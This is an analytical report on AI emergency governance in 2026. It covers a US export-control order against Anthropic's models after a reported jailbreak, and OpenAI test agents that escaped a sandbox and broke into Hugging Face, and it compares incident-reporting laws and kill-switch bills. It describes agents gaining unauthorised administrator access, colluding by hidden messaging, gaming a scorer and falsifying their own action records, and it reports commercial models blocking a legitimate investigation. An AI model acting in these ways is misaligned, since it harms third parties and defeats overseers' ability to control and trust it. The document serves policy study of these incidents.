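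Anthropic argues that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. If so, finding one is only weak evidence that someone will find a universal jailbreak. Suppose there was a 5% chance that someone would soon find a universal jailbreak, and that a narrow one was certain to turn up in that case and 95% likely otherwise. Finding a narrow one then raises the probability of a universal one only to about 5.2%. But Amazon reported this narrow jailbreak two days after the release. If such a quick discovery is three times as likely when safeguards are weak enough to fail completely, the probability rises to about 14%.

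Both figures are only illustrations, and some evidence pointed the other way. Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the release without finding a universal jailbreak. On the public evidence, the discovery justified urgent further testing, and perhaps a pause of a few days. It is harder to see how it justified cutting off every foreigner from both models. Officials may have had secret information about China that could make the decision look better. But a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms company at the government's earlier request, so a narrower measure was available for that danger.

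A short voluntary pause would have been a staged response, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have prevented the order. Anthropic probably overestimated how much time it had to offer one. Still, 90 minutes is very little time to decide whether to withdraw a product over a threat that nobody has described in detail.

### How the order ended

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. In a letter of 26 June, he wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*, 2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he also cited, without elaborating, significant progress and a promise by Anthropic to work on standards for future releases.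 On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. If Anthropic is right that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, the classifier made the model less useful to programmers and added very little safety. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards.

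No court ruled on whether the order was legal. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why it might have failed in court. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked it. Lutnick also used the rule on military intelligence, which applies to particular countries, to restrict foreigners from everywhere. The law firm accepts, however, that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for concern.

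The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, says in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the company dropped the case once access returned.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask what tests supported the order, whether the Commerce Department had judged other models by the same standard, and what would persuade it to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). These were the right questions. The members asked for a reply by 26 June, but none appears to be public.

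Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, faced similar questions at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said that other departments had not conducted a review and that none was required. He referred members to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department, for the technical assessment. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested Fable's original and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The researchers may have reached that view only after the order, but it makes the unpublished evaluation even more important.

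Apparently no one has formally reviewed the decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a briefing for Congress last updated in October, describes the events and possible effects but does not judge whether the order was justified.

### Who paid, and who could check

Anthropic decided on the precaution in 2025 and bore most of the burden itself. In 2026 the government decided, and the burden fell on Anthropic, its customers and its foreign staff. Some of those customers were using the models to defend computer systems, so the shutdown may have increased the danger it was meant to reduce. A company that bears the burden of its own precautions has a reason to limit that burden that a government lacks. But it also has a reason to underrate harm to people who are not its customers, so leaving the decision to developers is not obviously safer.

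Both steps were technically reversible, since Anthropic could lower its protections and switching a model back on takes a day. The June order's effect on trust will last longer. The Congressional Research Service reports that other countries renewed their efforts to depend less on American technology, and a legal article on Mondaq now advises British businesses to plan for losing an AI service without warning.

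The order also changed how other developers behave. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June inviting developers to share powerful models with the government before release, but sharing was supposed to be voluntary. Kessler told the House that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't share them.

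Outsiders could not fully check the reasons for either decision. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains why the company believed its safeguards met the standard, but the public version leaves out proprietary details, preliminary analyses and anything that might help an attacker. Some of that secrecy is unavoidable. Readers could still follow Anthropic's argument, whereas in June 2026 they had to piece together the government's reasoning from leaks and from the company it had acted against.

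Mengesha and colleagues think the problem goes beyond any one decision. Developers' published thresholds differ substantially, and no one can reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. They expect commercial pressure to outweigh voluntary restraint unless someone can verify and enforce developers' commitments. Mengesha's own paper supports this with experiments on climate cooperation. Players who did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay stopped investing enough to avoid it, even though they wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. The paper proposes a public registry where developers and governments would record in advance what they would do in specified scenarios.

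Other critics object that acting without proof is arbitrary. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, called the handling of Fable and Mythos "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat at the House hearing, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic protested that applying the standard used for Fable to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

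Anthropic had itself restricted a model without proof a year earlier, but its two positions are compatible. Adding safeguards to a model that stays available is far less disruptive than withdrawing it, so a much lower probability of harm can justify it. The company also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. A precaution can be reasonable without proof, but it becomes arbitrary when nobody can tell what evidence would have changed the decision. The Emergency Committee's advice on Congo in June 2019 had the same problem. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government first. That is a capability threshold too, but the government has not published a way to measure whether a model meets it.

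Legislators have since proposed emergency powers written specifically for AI. For jailbreaks, Anthropic is drafting a scale of severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

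This would be a tiered alarm, with immediate countermeasures reserved for the worst cases. If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored close to zero on the first measure, and officials who disagreed would have had a specific claim to test. The scoring should not be left to developers, because a company facing a shutdown has a strong incentive to score a jailbreak low.

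## The AI agent break-ins of July 2026 and the proposed emergency powers

In July 2026, ten days after Anthropic's Fable 5 returned, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. An agent is an AI model set up to carry out long tasks with little human direction. Nobody had told these agents to attack another company. OpenAI had given them hacking exercises in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and they got out while looking for ways to cheat. Unlike the June order against Anthropic, which was about what someone might do with a model, this case involved an attack that had already happened. OpenAI did not know about it for nine days.

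### Who knew, and when

The table draws mainly on the technical report that OpenAI published in August and on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in a training run reach the internet without permission | One internal OpenAI team notices at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator access to an internal software service, and a monitoring tool raises an alert | On-call staff see unusual activity and let the test continue |
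| 4–5 July | The service crashes | OpenAI's responders discover the administrator access and shut the service down |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and agents reach the internet again the next day | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion that week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public learns that an AI agent was responsible, but not whose |
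| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about activity on its own systems | OpenAI, which sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its agents' role | The public |

Hugging Face handled its part well. By 16 July it had removed the intruder, called in outside specialists, reported the attack to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens. None of these steps required knowing whose model was responsible. It also promised that serious alerts would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the attack's weekend timing had slowed its response.

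Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with other companies' leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers.

OpenAI learned of its own role almost by accident. While investigating the alert of 19 July, its staff found Hugging Face access credentials that the agents had collected, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled some of these credentials because the attacker had used them. OpenAI started to contain the agents that day and told the public the next. As with Ebola in Congo two months earlier, most of the delay was in detecting the problem.

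The first public account obscured this. In its notice of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That was true of the activity on OpenAI's own systems, but according to the August report, it played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, which carries a Reuters investigation, reported that someone had alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed anything. An OpenAI spokeswoman complained of "several inaccuracies" but did not identify any, and OpenAI's later report confirmed the main dates.

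Governments seem to have depended largely on the victim and the press for information. OpenAI mentioned no government in its notice of 21 July. It announced its role the day after discovering it, so a legal reporting deadline that started at discovery would hardly have helped governments learn of it sooner. Such a deadline also does not speed up detection.

### The warnings before the break-in

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The 27 June alert is the hardest to judge fairly. Staff traced the unusual activity to a hacking test, so they had reason to expect strange behaviour, but they also found that agents were using the service to pass messages to each other, which nobody had intended.

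Stopping the test would have been cheap, though. Suppose that pausing for a few days to investigate cost $200,000, that a break-in at another company would cost $50 million in total, and that a pause would prevent half of such break-ins. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance of a break-in exceeds $200,000/$25 million, or 0.8%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that a reviewer would need to know how often similar alerts had led to nothing serious. Letting the test run was reasonable if OpenAI's staff had investigated 500 such alerts without finding anything serious, but not if they had seen only a few.

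By 5 July OpenAI had much better evidence. Its responders found that agents had given themselves administrator access and kept some control of the service for over a week. The responders took that copy of the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes the agents had used. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. The repairs dealt with weaknesses agents had already found, but OpenAI now knew that its agents would look for unknown ones, and within a day the agents had found another. OpenAI could have kept the tests paused until it had removed the service from the agents' environment, which it did after 20 July.

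The people who made these decisions lacked information that others in the company had. One team had noticed the agents' messages and unauthorised internet access in May, and on-call staff had seen the messages in June. But OpenAI reports that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand what the messages meant. In West Africa in 2014, warnings from experienced staff also failed to reach or convince the people in charge.

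By 23 July, OpenAI had understood what had happened and shut down the workloads running that family of research models. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It also delayed its next release, Astra.

### What METR could investigate

At OpenAI's invitation, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

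METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI had first said that they were after the solutions. Some of the exercises were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so agents looked for ways to make the scorer pass them anyway. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched that check on.

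The agents also tried to hide what they were doing. They researched ways to alter or delete the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway.

METR's access was unusually good for an outside group, but still limited. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that they had to rely on AI tools for much of the reading, and they describe these tools as often unreliable. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though METR states that nothing important to the conclusions was missing except where the report notes it.

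The investigation also did not cover OpenAI's own handling of the incident, and nearly all the transcripts came from after the warnings of June and early July. The only detailed account of why OpenAI staff let the test run on 27 June therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

METR admits that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and editing choices. One of its staff, Rif Saurous, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. A reader commenting on an online copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, suggested that the law should force companies to accept investigators once an incident passes a set severity. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with broad access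 to models and training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then, METR had documented 44 cases of agents from major developers defying users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results.

### The reporting rules already in force

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

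- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to harm such as death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

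"Catastrophic" means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The text that the California Legislature passed gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If the threat is imminent, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The public can also report incidents through an online portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

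The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act generally gives providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, 15 days to report a serious incident. The deadline is ten days for a death and two for disruption to critical infrastructure. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets similar deadlines for these developers and gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

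Most of these triggers require harm. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue that such rules miss dangers that developers can see earlier. For example, a company may notice that its model has helped someone with a biological weapon, but it cannot see whether that person goes on to build one. The authorities might eventually see the harm but not the conversation that led to it. Under a rule that requires confirmed harm, the company may therefore never learn that it has something to report.

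Gomez and colleagues call for a few triggers that apply before harm occurs, citing the diseases that governments must always report to the WHO. By their count, SB 53's clause on deception is the only trigger that works without confirmed harm.

### A test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues designed a framework with eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, and applied it to ten incidents. The assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the incident falls within scope. An incident that passes both tests is escalated immediately, even if no one has been harmed, if AI helped with weapons of mass destruction, someone stole a model's weights or the developer lost control of the model. The remaining criteria cover links to earlier incidents, the type and severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible damage in other countries, and near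 misses. The possible results are "escalate", which means that countries need to coordinate; "alert", which means that they should share information or offer support; and "discard", which means that no international response is needed.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Cyber-espionage by a Chinese-linked group using Anthropic's Claude; sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; Russian-aligned disinformation planted in AI training data |
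| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The deepfakes show why it matters to count incidents together. Grok's users made about 6,700 of them an hour at the peak. A single image might not reach the framework's threshold for severe harm, but millions could. SB 53 defines catastrophe by a single incident and has no provision for adding smaller ones together. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to count computer failures together when they share a cause.

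The test is less conclusive than its name suggests. Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents and judged the results themselves, so their claim that the framework is reliable means only that it gave the answers they thought right. They included few harmless events, so the test cannot show how many false alarms the framework would produce. Two of the five escalations, for the deepfakes and the psychological harm, seem to depend on the assessors' judgement, because neither case reached the required severity in any one category on the written scale. The finding about confirmed harm is still convincing, because it comes mostly from the wording of the laws, which anyone can check, rather than from the test.

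The ricin plot reveals a weakness in the framework. It was excluded because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, so assessors using the framework can also end up waiting for proof. An assessor could instead have treated a possible link between a chatbot and a poison plot as grounds for an alert that would cause little disruption.

Gomez and colleagues would allow escalation before harm occurs if severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, there is little time to intervene, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the harm. Requiring that harm be likely is too strict for a report, though it makes more sense for a shutdown. Under the cost–loss rule, a report that takes a few hours to write can be worthwhile even if the probability of harm is well below 1%.

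### The proposed powers to shut models down

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives. According to Anadolu Agency, the homeland security secretary could issue an emergency order after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Incidents that would count include cases in which an AI system:

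- causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage through unintended conduct;
- sabotages an instruction to shut down;
- conceals its capabilities or actions from monitoring;
- pursues a goal its developer never intended;
- ignores instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting;
- changes its safety restrictions without permission, subverts a monitoring system or gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

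Officials would have to match the order to the danger. They could begin by limiting access, cutting computing power or disabling one capability. The company would carry out the order itself. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and later go to court, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. In late July the bill had not yet gone through committee, and it would need to pass both chambers and get the president's signature.

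In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required AI developers to build in a kill switch. In September 2026, after the break-ins, he ordered state agencies to work out how to require one, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes its proposed trigger for an emergency shutdown as compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans will lose control.

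A state order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. After every order, the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate, draw lessons and update its guidance. Neither the WHO's rules nor the June export controls on Anthropic automatically led to such a review.

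The state would intervene only if a developer failed to contain a dangerous system. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the power would apply when developers refuse to do so, and that the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Al Bayan's Arabic-language report *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that the state could also step in when a developer is unable to act, and that imminent catastrophic risks would have to be reported within 24 hours. It also reports that the agencies concede that models already running on outside servers would be hard to switch off.

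The recommendations have no legal force yet. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### The triggers applied to July

The table applies each trigger to the attack on Hugging Face and the events that led up to it.

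| Trigger | Met? | Earliest date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: death, injury or catastrophe | No | – | No reported deaths or injuries, and limited damage |
| SB 53: deceiving the developer | Arguably | 20 July, when OpenAI began examining the attack | Agents falsified some records of their actions |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | Probably not | – | No reported harm to health or disruption of critical infrastructure |
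| EU code: serious cybersecurity breach | Probably, if the code covers internal tests | 20 July | The two companies' evidence matched |
| Kill Switch Act: 10 deaths or $100 million | No | – | No reported harm on that scale |
| Kill Switch Act: listed conduct | Yes, but the exception for tests may apply | 20 July | Agents falsified records and pursued unintended goals |
| California's proposal: serious risk of losing control | Arguably, but OpenAI was already acting | 20 July | Agents had escaped and attacked another company |
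| Gomez and colleagues: loss of the developer's control | Probably | 5 July | Agents had given themselves administrator access |

SB 53's deception clause is the most debatable case among the laws in force. Its exception for tests does not clearly apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. It is harder to say whether small falsifications, meant to fool a scorer, showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If they did, and OpenAI discovered them on 20 July, it owed California a report by 4 August. Outsiders cannot tell whether it filed one, because the state keeps the reports confidential.

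In Europe, the difficulty is that the AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market. The research model that drove most of the attack was never meant for release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already on sale. If the code applied, OpenAI's five-day deadline passed on 25 July.

The Kill Switch Act might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Anadolu Agency notes that the bill's emergency provisions are generally meant for dangerous behaviour outside structured tests. A court might decide that the agents left the test when they attacked a real company, but a law written in response to this attack should not leave that in doubt. The bill also covers only companies that sell access to a system and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it may not apply to a research model that earns nothing. This is a serious gap because companies' most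 capable models are often still in testing and not yet for sale.

Even where a trigger was met, an order could have done little about the attack itself. Between 11 and 13 July no official knew about it. From 16 July officials could have known that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, but not which company to order to stop it. By the time anyone could identify the company, OpenAI was shutting the agents down itself.

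A report about the events of 5 July would have been more useful. If the law had treated the agents' administrator access as a reportable loss of control, a 15-day deadline would have let OpenAI wait until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Under California's proposed 48-hour deadline, the report would have been due on 7 July, the day the tests resumed and four days before the break-in. Somebody at the state agency would still have had to understand the report and press OpenAI to wait, which is a lot to expect in four days. But having to write it might have led OpenAI's managers to connect the warnings that different teams had seen.

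### Objections to emergency powers

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that fear of AI will lead officials to use emergency powers before there is an emergency. Many state emergency laws cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. A governor who declares an emergency under such a law may be able to suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. Legislators did not write these powers with AI in mind.

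Cato therefore wants an objective trigger, such as a finding by a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a company's own unverified warning would not be enough. A declaration would lapse quickly, perhaps within 14 days, unless the legislature approved it, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Legislators would also list the powers officials could use in an AI emergency. Cato points out that several states restricted emergency powers only after governors had used them against COVID-19, which in its view made the reforms reactive and needlessly partisan.

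Both proposals fall short of the demand for objective triggers. Under the Kill Switch Act, an AI system that pursues a goal its developer never intended could justify an order. Read literally, that includes reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. OpenAI describes reward hacking as a common problem in training and evaluations. If nearly every developer meets the trigger, it barely limits whom officials can act against. California's trigger, a "serious risk" of losing control, is narrower but also leaves a lot to judgement.

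Independent findings take time, however. METR's investigators first arrived nine days after OpenAI began to contain its agents, and they published their findings four weeks later. Cato replies that its reforms would not stop a governor from responding in the first hours of a crisis. That is true of the time limits, but less clearly true of the trigger. Cato's example of a suitable trigger, an AI system disrupting the power grid, involves harm that has already happened.

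Gomez and colleagues add that almost all the early evidence is inside the companies, which have the least reason to report it. On 5 July no independent body could have verified the loss of control, because nobody outside OpenAI knew of it. An official required to wait for outside confirmation of a company's own warning would have had to ignore the only evidence available.

Verification is sometimes quick, though. On 20 July, Hugging Face's separately collected records matched OpenAI's within hours, much as a radar can confirm a satellite's missile warning. A law could treat a victim's evidence as independent confirmation, and could require companies to give qualified inspectors standing access so that they can investigate without waiting for an invitation.

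How strict the trigger is should also depend on how drastic the power is. A company's own alarming evidence is plenty to justify a pause in testing that costs $200,000. Shutting down a popular product might cost $500 million, which even the certainty of a break-in like July's could not justify. A shutdown order needs a much larger danger and better evidence that the danger is real. The same reasoning supports requiring reports before any harm occurs, but ordering shutdowns only after someone outside the company has checked the case. If checking would take too long, a short temporary order should be available.

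Cato's time limit would do little harm in a case like this one. An order issued on 20 July would have lapsed on 3 August without the legislature's approval, and by then OpenAI had already stopped the model. California would instead let the officials who declared the emergency decide when the danger had passed, and they might expect more blame for lifting an order too early than for keeping it too long.
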